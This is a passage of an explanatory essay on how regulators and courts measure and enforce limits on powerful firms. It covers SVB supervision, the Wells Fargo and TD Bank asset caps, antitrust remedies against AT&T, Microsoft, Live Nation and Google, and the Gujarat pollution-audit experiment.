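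Quarles's departure doesn't settle the argument, since the rules he introduced stayed in force and a cautious culture can outlast the official who encouraged it. But Barr and Bowman, who disagree about nearly everything else, both concluded that supervisors had seen warning signs and moved too slowly.

Bowman later claimed that none of the 54 findings supervisors issued to SVB from 2019 onward dealt with its core financial risks, according to The Ritz Herald's *Fed's Bowman Calls for Clearer Accountability in Bank Supervision After SVB Lessons*. That is hard to reconcile with the November 2022 action on interest rate risk, though she may regard that action as a criticism of the bank's procedures rather than of the risk itself. Either way, dozens of open findings did not make the bank safer.

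SVB's supervisors had enough information but did too little with it, so more examiners would probably have produced only more findings. A rule requiring SVB to subtract its unrealized bond losses from its capital might have helped more. Its capital ratio would have collapsed during 2022, and nobody at the Fed would have needed the confidence to overrule the bank's managers. But such a rule would also make capital swing with interest rates, and a sound bank with loyal depositors might have to raise money or cut lending because of losses it would never suffer.

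### Lighter supervision in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 Bowman announced that the Federal Reserve Board's supervision division would shrink from about 500 employees to 350 by the end of 2026, mostly through retirements and voluntary departures, according to Banking Dive, which saw her memo. The cut mainly affects the staff in Washington who set examination policy, because the 12 regional Reserve Banks carry out most examinations.

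Bowman has also narrowed the examinations. In a January 2026 speech, *Modernizing Supervision And Regulation*, she argued that supervision can drift toward "subjective, politicized, or tangential issues" and that examiners should concentrate on risks that could cause a bank to fail. In February the Fed began reviewing its old warnings to banks. Bloomberg's *Federal Reserve to Drop Some Prior Demands on Banks to Fix Flaws* described a staff memo under which a supervisory finding must concern a flaw that would create "a significant probability of higher-than-normal harm" to the bank's finances. The Fed may downgrade other warnings to observations, which the bank doesn't have to act on.

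Bowman has a good argument in the case of SVB, where examiners produced a lot of paperwork but missed the danger, or at least failed to stop it. She has also tried to speed up decisions. Examiners now send monthly reports of unresolved concerns directly to senior officials. In October 2026 she announced that five regional leaders would take charge of supervision, and said the Fed's many committees gave staff "plausible deniability", according to The Standard's *Fed plans to overhaul bank supervision responsibilities, Bowman says*.

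Bowman's critics think examiners will hear a different message. Mint's *How Trump's ally at the Fed is remaking bank oversight* reported that supervisors had sidelined some examiners or taken them off the job after banks complained to Bowman. Daniel Tarullo, a former Fed governor, said staff would notice that "people who push a little bit harder on the banks, they get reprimanded". Senator Elizabeth Warren accused the Fed of repeating its approach from before the 2008 crisis.

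The higher threshold for warnings is also hard to reconcile with Starling's diagnosis. If examiners held back because they feared being wrong, requiring them to show a significant probability of harm will make them hold back more. A focus on financial risk would have covered SVB in late 2022, when its losses were already enormous. But the best time to correct its faulty method of estimating interest rate risk was 2021, when its bonds had not yet lost much value and the fault would have looked like a procedural shortcoming.

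### Lending through other firms

Bowman also argues that strict rules push lending out of banks. In a speech quoted in Quartz's *Federal Reserve plans to cut banking oversight staff by 30%*, she said some regulations had encouraged banks to limit their activities, "pushing those functions outside of the banking system". Lower capital requirements would weaken that incentive, but they would also provide less protection.

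A bank can still bear some of the risk of a loan that it doesn't make directly. Suppose a company wants to borrow $100 million. Instead of lending the money itself, a bank lends $70 million to a private credit fund, which adds $30 million from its investors and makes the loan. If the company fails and repays only $60 million, the investors lose their $30 million and the bank loses $10 million. A direct loan would have cost the bank $40 million, so it is reasonable to require less capital for the loan to the fund. The conduits before 2008 had no sizable cushion of this kind, and the banks took nearly all the losses. But bank examiners don't examine the fund's borrowers, and a bank that lends to many similar funds could suffer losses on all of them in the same recession.

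In a risk-transfer deal, the loans stay on the bank's books and the bank pays outside investors to absorb the first losses. Suppose investors put up $1 billion in cash to cover the first $1 billion of losses on a $10 billion pool of loans. If the pool loses $600 million, the investors bear all of it, and supervisors are right to let the bank hold less capital. Now suppose the bank had lent the investors $700 million of that cash, with only their stake in the deal as security. After the loss, the stake is worth $400 million. If the investors have no other assets, the bank loses $300 million on the risk it had paid them to take.

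The capital rule can treat these two deals differently only if someone finds out where the investors got their money. The bank knows about its own loans, but the investors may have borrowed from a different bank, which moves the risk to a lender with no connection to the original pool. Tracing the money would take examiners who can see several banks' records at once, so extra staff could make a real difference here, unlike with the conduits.

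## The Federal Reserve's limit on the size of Wells Fargo, 2018 to 2025

A bank's total assets are much easier to measure than the risks it takes. From 2018 to 2025 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo, one of the largest US banks, from increasing its total assets above their level at the end of 2017. The bank appears to have complied with this cap, even though it reported the figure itself.

The limit followed a scandal over sales targets. Between 2002 and 2016, employees opened millions of accounts and other products without customers' permission, according to Muccigrosso's *What's next for Wells Fargo as asset cap penalty ends?* (2025). The Fed concluded that the bank had pursued growth without a system for managing risk across the whole company, so serious problems had not been reported to its directors. On February 2, 2018, it ordered Wells Fargo to improve its governance and risk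 management and to stop growing until it had done so. The bank also agreed to replace four directors that year. The Federal Reserve's *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018) explained that the bank could still take deposits and make loans.

Regulators had often restricted the growth of banks that were short of capital. Karen Petrou, a banking consultant, said in American Banker's *Wells Fargo's asset cap is turning 5. How will it end?* that it was new to use such a limit to punish a bank for mistreating customers and for weak internal controls.

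### How the order measured size

Paragraph 5 of the Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist Issued Upon Consent* relied on form FR Y-9C, the financial report that large bank holding companies file every quarter. Wells Fargo's average total assets over "the current calendar quarter and the immediate preceding calendar quarter" had to stay below its "total consolidated assets reported as of December 31, 2017", about $1.95 trillion.

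Wells Fargo could therefore exceed the ceiling for a while. If its assets averaged $1.92 trillion in one quarter, they could average $1.98 trillion in the next. Under FFIEC's *Schedule RC-K* (2017), the federal instructions for the matching form that individual banks file, a bank calculates each quarterly average from its balances at the close of every day or every Wednesday.

This averaging makes Lehman Brothers' quarter-end method nearly useless, because removing $50 billion of assets for the last week of a quarter would lower the daily average by only $3.8 billion. A bank that reported Wednesday balances could move assets out every Wednesday, but it would have to do so 13 times a quarter without anyone noticing.

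### Why the bank's own figure was enough

Nobody outside Wells Fargo kept a separate record of its total assets. The form that holding companies use to report their finances makes their directors and senior managers responsible for the controls over the figures, as a copy filed by another bank shows (MUFG Americas' *Consolidated Financial Statements for Holding Companies* (2024)). The Fed's order brought in outside experts, but only to review governance and risk management.

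Borrowers knew what they owed Wells Fargo, and banks that traded with it kept their own records, so many outsiders each knew part of its total assets. To hide $50 billion of loans, Wells Fargo would have had to leave them out of its accounts while still collecting the payments. Outside auditors test those accounts, investors can sue over false ones, and Fed examiners work with the largest banks all year. If the hidden loans earned 1 percent a year after costs, the bank would have gained $500 million a year from a fraud that many employees would have had to know about. It would also have been deceiving the officials whose approval it needed to have the limit lifted.

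Most of this explanation is inference. Auditors, lawsuits and resident examiners are normal for a bank of this size, but nothing in the order or the Fed's later announcements shows that anyone used them to check the bank's total assets against the limit.

The Fed required every director to sign the order, and Wells Fargo gave up its right to a hearing and to judicial review, so the Fed didn't have to win a trial before the limit took effect. Fining the bank for a breach would have required a further decision, but the limit itself stayed in place, without a new vote, until officials agreed in writing to lift it. It would have remained even if the Fed had lost its quorum, whereas offenders go unpunished when the Federal Election Commission lacks one.

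### Seven years at the same size

At the end of 2018, Wells Fargo reported assets of $1.89 trillion, $56 billion less than a year earlier. Between the end of 2017 and the first quarter of 2025, the other large US banks grew by 18.5 to 141.8 percent while Wells Fargo barely grew, according to Risk.net's *Wells Fargo's seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead*. If it had grown as fast as the slowest of them, it would have had about $360 billion more in assets.

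The Fed lifted the limit on June 3, 2025. Wells Fargo's assets grew by $82 billion in the next quarter and passed $2 trillion for the first time, as Risk.net reported in *Wells Fargo assets surpass $2trn as cap lift fuels expansion*. Such fast growth is good evidence that the limit had held the bank back. But the bank's damaged reputation might have slowed its growth even without the limit, and comparing it with its rivals overstates the limit's effect because some of their growth came from customers Wells Fargo turned away.

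The limit did not always hold the bank back. More than five years after the order, chief executive Charlie Scharf said it was "not a material limitation" then because of trends in deposits and loan demand, but he expected it to matter again, according to Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo CEO Says Fed Asset Cap Will Cause Pain, Eventually*.

The limit put the most pressure on deposits. A new deposit adds cash to a bank's assets, so Wells Fargo discouraged large corporate deposits to leave room for household savings and the money businesses use for payroll. Siddharth Vij, a finance professor who coauthored a study of the limit, told Muccigrosso that the bank lost deposits equal to 2.2 percent of all US bank deposits, and that many of the corporate ones went to regional banks. Large corporate deposits often exceed the amount the government insures, as most deposits at Silicon Valley Bank did, so the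 order may have left some smaller banks more exposed to a run.

### Pandemic loans and growth without assets

During the pandemic, the Fed changed what counted toward the limit. Price reported for Reuters that in April 2020 Wells Fargo said the limit allowed it to accept only $10 billion of applications under the Paycheck Protection Program, a federal scheme of loans to small businesses. Three days later the Fed exempted loans made under that program and under its own planned Main Street Lending Program. The bank had to pass the benefits from these loans to the Treasury or to approved nonprofits that support small businesses, according to the Federal Reserve (2020). The exemption was public, and this condition left the bank little to gain from stretching it.

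Wells Fargo could also change its mix of assets without exceeding the limit. By April 2020 it had cut its cash and expanded its lending against securities, according to Risk.net's *How the Fed's asset cap changed Wells Fargo*. Another Risk.net analysis, *Constrained by Fed cap, RWA density rises at Wells Fargo*, found that risk-weighted assets rose from 64.6 to 65.8 percent of total assets during 2018. The average dollar of assets became slightly riskier, but the bank's total risk-weighted assets fell because it had shrunk. One year of data is not enough to tell whether the limit caused the change.

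Some businesses, such as advising on mergers, bring in fees without adding much to a bank's balance sheet. Wells Fargo's investment banking fees rose 62 percent in 2024, according to The Daily Upside's *Unshackled Wells Fargo Fights to Regain Momentum Lost in Penalty Box*. The bank also sold a $10 billion student loan portfolio and its asset management division, among other businesses. Scharf said long-term strategy had driven the sales and any room they made under the limit was a bonus.

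None of this broke the order, but total assets had little to do with the original harm. Two million fake accounts holding $50 each would have added $100 million, or about 0.005 percent of the limit, so Wells Fargo could have opened millions more without coming close to a breach. The Fed limited the bank's size to put pressure on its managers, and earning more from fees would reduce that pressure. In December 2022 Rohit Chopra, then director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), complained that product launches and growth initiatives had "delayed needed reform".

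### The conditions for lifting the limit

The order's other requirements were much harder to measure than the limit on assets. The bank's directors had to plan for "an effective and independent firmwide risk management function", among many other improvements. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco and the Fed's head of supervision would decide whether the plans and the results were adequate. Anyone could compare the bank's reported assets with the ceiling, but two experienced examiners might disagree about whether its risk management was effective.

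The order required the first outside review of the improvements by September 30, 2018, though the San Francisco Fed could extend the deadline.

| Date | Progress toward lifting the limit |
|---|---|
| February 2018 | Tim Sloan, then chief executive, says the bank might satisfy the Fed by September 30 |
| May 2018 | He now expects the limit to last into the first part of 2019 |
| Early 2019 | The bank expects the limit to last beyond the end of the year |
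| March 2019 | Sloan steps down, and the bank stops making predictions |
| August 2020 | Bloomberg reports that the Fed rejected the bank's first plan almost two years earlier and is waiting for a new one |
| September 2024 | The bank sends the Fed an outside review, according to press reports |
| June 2025 | The Fed lifts the limit |
| March 2026 | The Fed ends the rest of the order after a second outside review |

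The bank had good reason to hurry because the limit, unlike a fine, cost it more with every month of delay. By August 2020 it had lost about $4 billion in profit, according to a Bloomberg estimate in InvestmentNews' *Wells Fargo asset cap has hit bank hard* (2020). That was more than the $3 billion it paid to settle with the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The estimate assumes that Wells Fargo would otherwise have grown as fast and as profitably as its competitors, so the true cost may have been lower.

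Even so, the reforms took more than seven years. Wells Fargo was slow at first. The Fed rejected its first plan, and the bank later missed an April 2020 deadline for a new one. The Fed's standards may also have been unclear. Outsiders can't tell how much each problem contributed to the delay, because exchanges between a bank and its supervisors are confidential. David Zaring, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, called the process "problematically untransparent" and warned that regulators could use vague criticism of risk management to restrict any bank. Greg Baer, who led a trade group for large banks, wanted the Fed to explain where Wells Fargo stood or lift the limit.

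### Whether the Fed lifted it too early

In a November 2024 letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren said she thought the Fed was about to lift the limit too easily (Warren, 2024). She listed fines and settlements from the years under the limit, including a 2022 CFPB order to pay $3.7 billion over the treatment of more than 16 million customers. In September 2024, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) had ordered 40 corrective actions on the bank's controls against money laundering. Warren also objected that the Fed would rely on a review that Wells Fargo had paid for.

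Her list is mixed evidence on whether the reforms worked, because fines often come years after the conduct. The forging of client signatures on the list began in 2016, before the limit. But she also lists the bank's suspension of mortgage payments without borrowers' consent in 2020, and the money laundering case suggests that the bank's controls were still weak in 2024.

The Fed made its own assessment before lifting the limit, in addition to the review that Wells Fargo paid for, and it had to approve the reviewers and the scope of their work (Federal Reserve, 2025). Michael Barr, who had blamed timid supervision for the failure of Silicon Valley Bank, supported the decision. In *Statement on Wells Fargo Asset Cap Termination by Governor Michael S. Barr* (2025), he credited management, the board and strict supervision, and added that all three would need to continue. His support makes it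 harder to dismiss the decision as simple deregulation.

Warren and Representative Maxine Waters urged the Fed to reverse its removal of the asset cap, according to The MortgagePoint's *Congress Questions Wells Fargo Asset Cap Removal*. Later that month Warren (2025) complained that officials had not waited for the bank to go a year "without a major financial scandal". Outsiders could at least apply that test, although the result would depend on how quickly regulators uncovered misconduct.

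The Fed ended the whole order on March 5, 2026, after finding that the improvements had proved effective (Federal Reserve, 2026). Wells Fargo then had no public consent orders for the first time in at least 15 years (Bloomberg, *Wells Fargo Free of Consent Orders for First Time in 15 Years*, 2026). Outsiders can see that the bank stayed within its size limit for seven years, but they largely have to trust the Fed that the bank's governance improved.

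### TD Bank

The OCC imposed the same kind of limit in October 2024, when TD Bank's US business pleaded guilty to money laundering charges, capping the combined assets of TD's two US banking subsidiaries at $434 billion. The Fed had capped the whole of Wells Fargo, but the OCC's limit did not cover TD Securities or the group's Canadian and other global businesses (TD Bank Group, 2024). TD could therefore keep growing in those businesses, and some lending might move to them.

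The consent order, reproduced in TD Bank's *Form 6-K* (2024), also measures size differently. Like the Fed's order, it averages two quarters, but it takes each quarter's figure from the balance sheet on the last day of the quarter. A bank that moved $50 billion off its books for the last week of both quarters would lower its measured size by the full $50 billion, compared with $3.8 billion under a daily average. OCC examiners might well notice such a move, but the formula would not prevent it.

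On the other hand, the OCC can respond more strongly to slow reform. If TD misses the agreed deadline for fixing its controls, the OCC may order it to shrink by up to 7 percent, or about $30 billion, and by up to another 7 percent for each further year of noncompliance, according to the OCC's *Fact Sheet* (2024). TD's limit also lasts until the bank has met all the order's requirements and the OCC ends the order, while the Fed lifted Wells Fargo's limit nine months before it ended the rest of its order. But an OCC official may temporarily suspend TD's limit in "unusual circumstances", and the OCC can also choose not to make TD shrink.

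## Breaking up a monopoly or policing its conduct

The Federal Reserve could limit the size of Wells Fargo with one number from a quarterly report, but American antitrust law has no such number. A firm may keep a monopoly it won with a better product, but it may not gain or protect one by shutting out rivals. A court must therefore decide what the firm did wrong and then choose a remedy.

A structural remedy changes what a firm owns, usually through a divestiture, the forced sale or spin-off of part of its business. A behavioral remedy, or conduct rule, changes what the firm may do but leaves its assets intact. Officials can do most of the checking on a divestiture once, by confirming that the firm has handed over the assets and the new owner can run them. They must check a conduct rule for as long as it lasts, and the firm knows its own software, contracts and motives better than any monitor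 does.

A breakup also removes a firm's motive to favor its own business, while a conduct rule leaves that motive in place. For example, a firm that keeps its ticketing business but promises not to favor it still profits from steering customers there.

### AT&T

In 1974 the Justice Department sued AT&T, which ran most local telephone service in the United States, carried nearly all long-distance calls and made telephone equipment. Long-distance rivals needed AT&T's local networks to reach their customers, and the department accused AT&T of obstructing those rivals. A 1956 settlement already restricted AT&T's conduct by confining it mainly to regulated telephone service.

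The new case ended in a structural settlement. On January 1, 1984, AT&T spun off its 22 local companies as seven regional firms and kept its long-distance and manufacturing businesses. AT&T could no longer use the local networks against its rivals, and nobody had to inspect it to make sure. Its share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90 percent in 1984 to about half in 1996. The break-up was not the only cause, because the settlement also included a conduct rule requiring the local companies to give every long-distance carrier equal connections.

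The seven regional firms still had local monopolies, so the settlement barred them from offering long-distance service, making telephone equipment and selling information services. Judge Harold Greene spent more than a decade overseeing these rules. A regional firm could get a waiver from him if it showed no substantial possibility that it would use its monopoly to impede competition in the new market. By the early 1990s a request could take years. In 1991, after an appeals court told him to reconsider, Greene lifted the ban on information services, though he wrote that he would have kept it if the choice had been his. Congress ended the arrangement in 1996.

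A regional firm could hardly sell long-distance service in secret. Deciding what the rules covered and when they had outlived their purpose was harder than detecting violations. In 1993 a court convicted one of the seven, NYNEX, of criminal contempt for breaking the information services ban, but an appeals court overturned the conviction because the ban had not been clear enough.

### Microsoft

The government sued Microsoft in 1998 for illegally protecting the monopoly of its Windows operating system, partly by restricting computer makers that wanted to promote a rival web browser. In 2000 a judge ordered Microsoft to split in two. An appeals court agreed in 2001 that Microsoft had broken the law but threw out the break-up order, partly because the judge had not held a hearing on the remedy. The Justice Department then agreed to a settlement that set rules for Microsoft's conduct.

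The November 2002 judgment was meant to last five years. It barred Microsoft from retaliating against computer makers that promoted rival software. It also made the company license the protocols Windows computers use to communicate with Microsoft's servers, so that competitors could build servers that worked equally well with Windows.

A technical committee of three software experts monitored compliance at Microsoft's expense. Microsoft chose one member, the plaintiffs chose another, and those two chose the third. Arnao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Technical Committee*, credit the committee's success to its deep access. It had a presence at Microsoft's offices and could interview employees, read source code and test products. But the plaintiffs could not use its findings as evidence in court, so they would have had to use other sources to prove any breach it found.

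The committee could see that Microsoft's technical documents for the protocols were incomplete, but Microsoft still had to write usable ones. In 2006 Microsoft began rewriting them and agreed to extend the protocol-licensing part of the judgment by two years. In January 2008 Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly extended most of the rest to November 2009 because competitors had not yet had the full benefit of the licenses. She said the extension was not a punishment. A further extension kept the judgment in force until May 2011, so a remedy meant to last five years lasted eight and a half.

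When the judgment against Microsoft ended, Windows still ran on about nine in ten personal computers. Defenders of the judgment reply that Google and other internet companies grew during those years without Microsoft shutting them out as it had shut out the Netscape browser. It is hard to tell whether the judgment protected them, because the spread of the web might have done so anyway.

### Live Nation

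In 2010 the Justice Department allowed Live Nation, the largest concert promoter in the country, to merge with Ticketmaster, the largest ticket seller. Arenas choose who sells their tickets, but they also need Live Nation's concerts. The merged company could therefore threaten to withhold concerts from an arena that chose another ticket seller.

The settlement prohibited this kind of retaliation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Live Nation settles with Justice Department, avoiding skirmish over ticketing practices* (2019). Its structural part made Ticketmaster sell a smaller ticketing business and license its software to AEG, a rival promoter. But the company kept both the concerts and the main ticketing business, so it still had the means and a reason to retaliate.

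In January 2020 the Department of Justice told the court that Live Nation had violated the settlement "repeatedly and over the course of several years" (*Plaintiff United States' Memorandum in Support of Motion to Modify Final Judgment*, 2020). In one alleged case, Ticketmaster's president warned that the response to a switch would be "nuclear". Live Nation denied wrongdoing but agreed with the department to extend the settlement by five and a half years, with an independent monitor and a $1 million penalty for each violation (Pollstar, *DOJ Proposes To 'Significantly Modify' Consent Decree With Live Nation, Ticketmaster*).

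Retaliation is hard to detect because every booking decision can have an innocent explanation, such as weak demand or a scheduling conflict. Suppose Live Nation places 4,500 concerts a year and moves 45 of them to punish arenas. A monitor who checked 100 bookings at random would on average find one of the 45, and it would look much like the others.

A monitor could do better by studying arenas that had recently changed ticket sellers. The government did this for its later lawsuit and found that these arenas lost about five Live Nation concerts a year, worth about $1.5 million in revenue, according to Bloomberg Law's *Live Nation Freezes Out Venues That Ditch Ticketmaster, US Says* (2026). A rival would have to offer an arena that much more each year to compensate. The pattern is good evidence of retaliation overall, but it doesn't show which bookings broke the rule, and the $1 million penalty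 applies to each violation.

The penalty may also have been too small. If the company kept a ticketing contract worth $2 million in profit by threatening an arena, it would make money even if it were certain to be caught and fined.

Arenas were the obvious witnesses, but they had little reason to report threats. AEG (2026) told the Justice Department in a comment that Ticketmaster shares its ticket fees with arenas and that an arena that complained might lose concerts. AEG competes with Live Nation in promotion and ticketing, so it would gain from a breakup. But SeatGeek, another competitor, offered arenas "retaliation insurance", which suggests that arenas took the risk seriously. AEG also noted that the threat works even when unspoken. If an arena stays with Ticketmaster because it expects retaliation, Live Nation may not have broken any rule.

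In May 2024 the Justice Department and several states sued Live Nation, and they later asked the court to make it sell Ticketmaster. The trial began in March 2026. About a week later, the Justice Department settled without requiring a sale, while 33 states and Washington, D.C., continued the case. In April a jury found that Ticketmaster had illegally monopolized ticketing at major concert venues and that Live Nation had illegally monopolized large amphitheaters. Houghton (2026) reported in *Live Nation Legal Tracker* that the jury put the average overcharge at $1.72 per ticket, which the law triples.

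The federal settlement would extend the ban on retaliation for eight years and limit new exclusive ticketing contracts to four years. Live Nation would also give up 13 exclusive booking agreements with amphitheaters, according to MLex's *US DOJ files impact statement on Live Nation deal* (2026). Judge Arun Subramanian must decide whether the settlement serves the public interest. Live Nation disclosed in October that President Trump had spoken with its chief executive by phone in February, shortly before the deal. A monopolist that can reach the president has a way to weaken enforcement that no monitor could prevent, although the disclosure doesn't show that the call changed the terms.

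As of late November 2026 the judge had not ruled on the settlement or on Live Nation's requests to overturn the verdict. If the verdict stands, he will hold a trial on remedies as early as February 2027, where the states will ask him to order the sale of Ticketmaster. Live Nation plans to appeal, which could delay any break-up into 2028.

### The Google search judgment

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text ads that appear with search results. Google had paid companies such as Apple to make it the exclusive default search engine on their devices and browsers. The government asked him to order the sale of Google's Chrome browser and to ban the payments altogether.

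He refused both requests and also declined to require screens on which users choose a search engine. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), he rejected the payment ban because it would harm other companies. He instead prohibited exclusive deals and ordered Google to give qualified competitors information about its search index and some data on its users' searches. Google must also supply them with search results and text ads to show their own users.

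The ban on exclusive deals is fairly easy to check, because the other party to a contract has a copy. The Justice Department has obtained one of Google's recent agreements to review. The rules on data and search results are harder to check. Suppose results reach Google's own users in 0.3 seconds and a competitor's users in 0.5. Google might have slowed the competitor's results on purpose, or the extra step of sending them through the competitor might account for the delay. A monitor would need access to Google's systems to find out.

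Mehta therefore ordered a technical committee modeled partly on Microsoft's. It has five members rather than three, can demand documents from Google and can hire staff at Google's expense. The plaintiffs approve the staff and the budget and are responsible for enforcing the judgment. The Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026), filed on May 4, describes the committee's first months.

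| Date | Progress |
|---|---|
| December 5, 2025 | Mehta issues the final judgment, which lasts six years |
| January 21, 2026 | The court appoints the first three committee members |
| February 3 | The rules on Google's contracts take effect |
| March 30 | The three members finish signing their agreements and start work |
| April 14 | Google sends a first draft of the agreement on access to its source code |
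| May 1 | The three members name their choices for the other two seats |
| Late fall 2026 or early winter 2027 | Earliest date at which competitors can expect data and search results |

The report's evidence on Google's cooperation is mixed. On April 2 the plaintiffs forwarded the committee's request to interview a Google employee who knew about data security, and a month later Google had not named one. The committee waited about three weeks for its first expenses to be paid. The plaintiffs also rejected Google's first choice of compliance officer. But when the committee demanded documents about existing search licenses on April 27, Google sent some within four days.

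Some of the delay was predictable. Mehta had allowed a year to set up the committee, and if competitors receive data in December 2026, only about ten months will have passed since the rules took effect. Even so, he said at a hearing on October 30 that he was worried about how long the preparations were taking (Koenig (2026), in *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*). In November the committee advised him on a technical question that a judge could not easily settle alone. It said that Google could supply search results to AI companies and still prevent them from using the results to ground their models' answers (Koenig (2026), in *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results*).

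Arnao and colleagues expect Google to resist, and they warn, based on European cases, that it may exploit unclear procedures and choose designs that formally comply but work badly for competitors. One contributor works for DuckDuckGo, a search engine that stands to benefit from the judgment. Still, Microsoft's slowness in producing documentation shows that a remedy can stall without any open breach.

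Mehta recognized the weakness of late checks in his rules for Google's competitors. The plaintiffs wanted to audit the companies that receive Google's data only when there was reason to suspect them. He instead required those companies to requalify every year, because "audits are conducted in hindsight, not with foresight". The same reasoning applies to Google, whose competitors might lose customers for months before the committee finished investigating a complaint.

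Both sides have appealed. Google argues that it earned its dominance, and it also challenges the orders to share data and search results. In its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), the Department of Justice defends those orders and argues that Mehta should have considered whether a payment ban was necessary to restore competition. When the government filed the brief on October 21, the appeals court had not scheduled oral argument. A ruling for Google could end the remedy after the committee has spent a year or more preparing it.

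Google also kept its business intact in a separate case over advertising technology, the software that sells ad space on websites. In September 2026 Judge Leonie Brinkema refused to order the sale of its ad exchange, AdX, which charges publishers a 20 percent fee. She chose conduct rules that open AdX's bids to competing software and stop Google from requiring publishers to use its products together. *Google should relax ad tech rules, appoint antitrust monitor, US judge finds*, in The Indian Express, reported that the rules will last six years, not the 15 the government wanted, and that the monitor will have less oversight than the government sought. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, complained that two judges had found Google guilty but left it with its competitive weapons. He works for the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting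 the government in both cases.

### What studies of merger remedies found

Four famous cases are too few to show which type of remedy usually works, but antitrust agencies have attached conditions to hundreds of mergers. In 2017 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a study of 89 merger orders from 2006 to 2012. It examined 50 of them in detail, mainly by interviewing buyers, competitors and customers. An order counted as successful if competition stayed at its pre-merger level or returned to it, normally within two or three years.

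| Remedy | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Sale of a complete, ongoing business | All |
| Sale of selected assets, such as some stores or a product line | About 70 percent |
| Mostly conduct rules, after a firm merged with a supplier or customer | All, but there were only a few |
| All 50 orders | More than 80 percent |

The FTC was evaluating its own remedies, and its staff had chosen each one to suit the merger. Complete businesses may succeed more often partly because the agency could find strong buyers for them. But it makes sense that they would do better than selected assets, since the buyer of a few assets must build the rest of the business itself.

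The economist John Kwoka reached a less favorable conclusion in his 2015 book *Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies*, which combined published studies of price changes after mergers. On average, prices rose by less than 10 percent after mergers that agencies approved with divestitures, and by more than 10 percent after those approved with conduct rules. Divestitures did better by this measure, but many still failed to preserve competition.

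Two FTC economists, Michael Vita and David Osinski, objected that Kwoka studied too few mergers, from too few industries, to support general conclusions, and that he did not give more weight to the more precise estimates. The small sample is a particular problem for conduct rules, which applied to only a handful of the mergers. Agencies may also have used conduct rules in harder cases, where no buyer was available for a divestiture. Kwoka's comparison therefore supports a preference for divestiture but is weak evidence of how much worse conduct rules are.

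### The case for conduct rules

In its 2020 manual on merger remedies, which AEG quotes, the Justice Department considered a conduct rule alone suitable only if the merger had large benefits that the firms could not get otherwise, a structural remedy was impossible, and the rule was enforceable and would completely cure the harm. The next administration withdrew the manual in 2022.

Defenders of conduct rules argue that a break-up can destroy the benefits of combining two businesses. Suppose one company owns the only railroad to a resort and the only hotel there, and the number of visitors is 100 minus the total price in dollars. If neither business has any costs, the company earns the most by charging $50 in total, which attracts 50 visitors. If a court splits the company up, the railroad and the hotel will each charge $33.33, because neither considers that raising its own price also drives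 away the other's customers. The total price rises to $66.67, and only 33 visitors come.

The split lowers what visitors pay if new hotels compete and the railroad either faces competition too or has its fares limited by a regulator. If only the hotels face competition and the price of a room falls to zero, the railroad will charge $50, so visitors will pay what they did before the split. The AT&T break-up met both conditions, since competitors entered the long-distance market and regulators controlled what the local companies charged.

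Break-ups can also fail when the new owner is weak. In 2015 the FTC let the supermarket chain Albertsons buy Safeway on the condition that the two companies sell 168 stores. Haggen, a chain of 18 stores, bought 146 of them and filed for bankruptcy within the year. Albertsons then bought back some of the stores it had been ordered to sell. One check at the time of the sale was not enough, because the remedy depended on Haggen surviving.

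Companies can reverse even a successful break-up through later mergers. By the end of 2006, four of the seven regional telephone companies and AT&T itself had merged back into one company. Officials had approved those mergers, and by then mobile phones and cable companies offered more competition than customers had in 1984.

Break-ups are also slow, and they may never happen. An appeals court overturned the order to break up Microsoft, and US agencies have failed in all three of their recent attempts to break up large technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. The Justice Department defended its settlement with Live Nation by arguing that it would free artists and venues much sooner than anything the states could win (Law360's *DOJ Defends Live Nation Deal As Boosting Competition Sooner*). A settlement does avoid years of appeals, but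 Live Nation has been under similar rules since 2010, and the government said in its own lawsuit they had not worked.

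## Pollution limits, paid auditors and automatic monitors

Economists can't randomly choose which monopolists to break up, but they have run experiments on pollution limits, which cap emissions rather than power. The experiments tested how accurately auditors measure emissions and how plants respond when measurement improves.

Most of the plants in these experiments were textile factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. None had the influence of a large bank or Live Nation, so the results may show what better measurement can do when the capped party is fairly weak.

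### Auditors whom the plants paid

In 1995 farmers in Gujarat sued the state government for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) by 3ie, a nonprofit that helped fund the research. The state's High Court responded by requiring many polluting factories to have an outside audit every year. An auditor visited each plant three times a year, measured its pollution and reported to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, which had too few inspectors for the about 20,000 plants it was responsible for.

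Each plant chose and paid its auditor, as companies do with financial auditors. As safeguards, a plant could not keep the same auditor for more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid about $480 for an audit on average, and some paid as little as $200, while a proper audit of a typical textile factory would have cost about $800. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported.

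The board thought the reports were too inaccurate to use for enforcement and barely reviewed them. Industry representatives then asked the High Court to abolish the audits, arguing that the board never followed them up, but they lost.

### The Gujarat audit experiment

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment with the board in 2009 and 2010, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). It covered all 473 plants that needed this kind of audit around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly assigned 233 plants to a reformed system and left the other 240 under the old one.

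| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid the auditor | The plant, about $480 on average | A central pool, $900 |
| Who checked the readings | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, for one reading in five |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, from $700 for the least accurate auditors to $1,050 for the most accurate |

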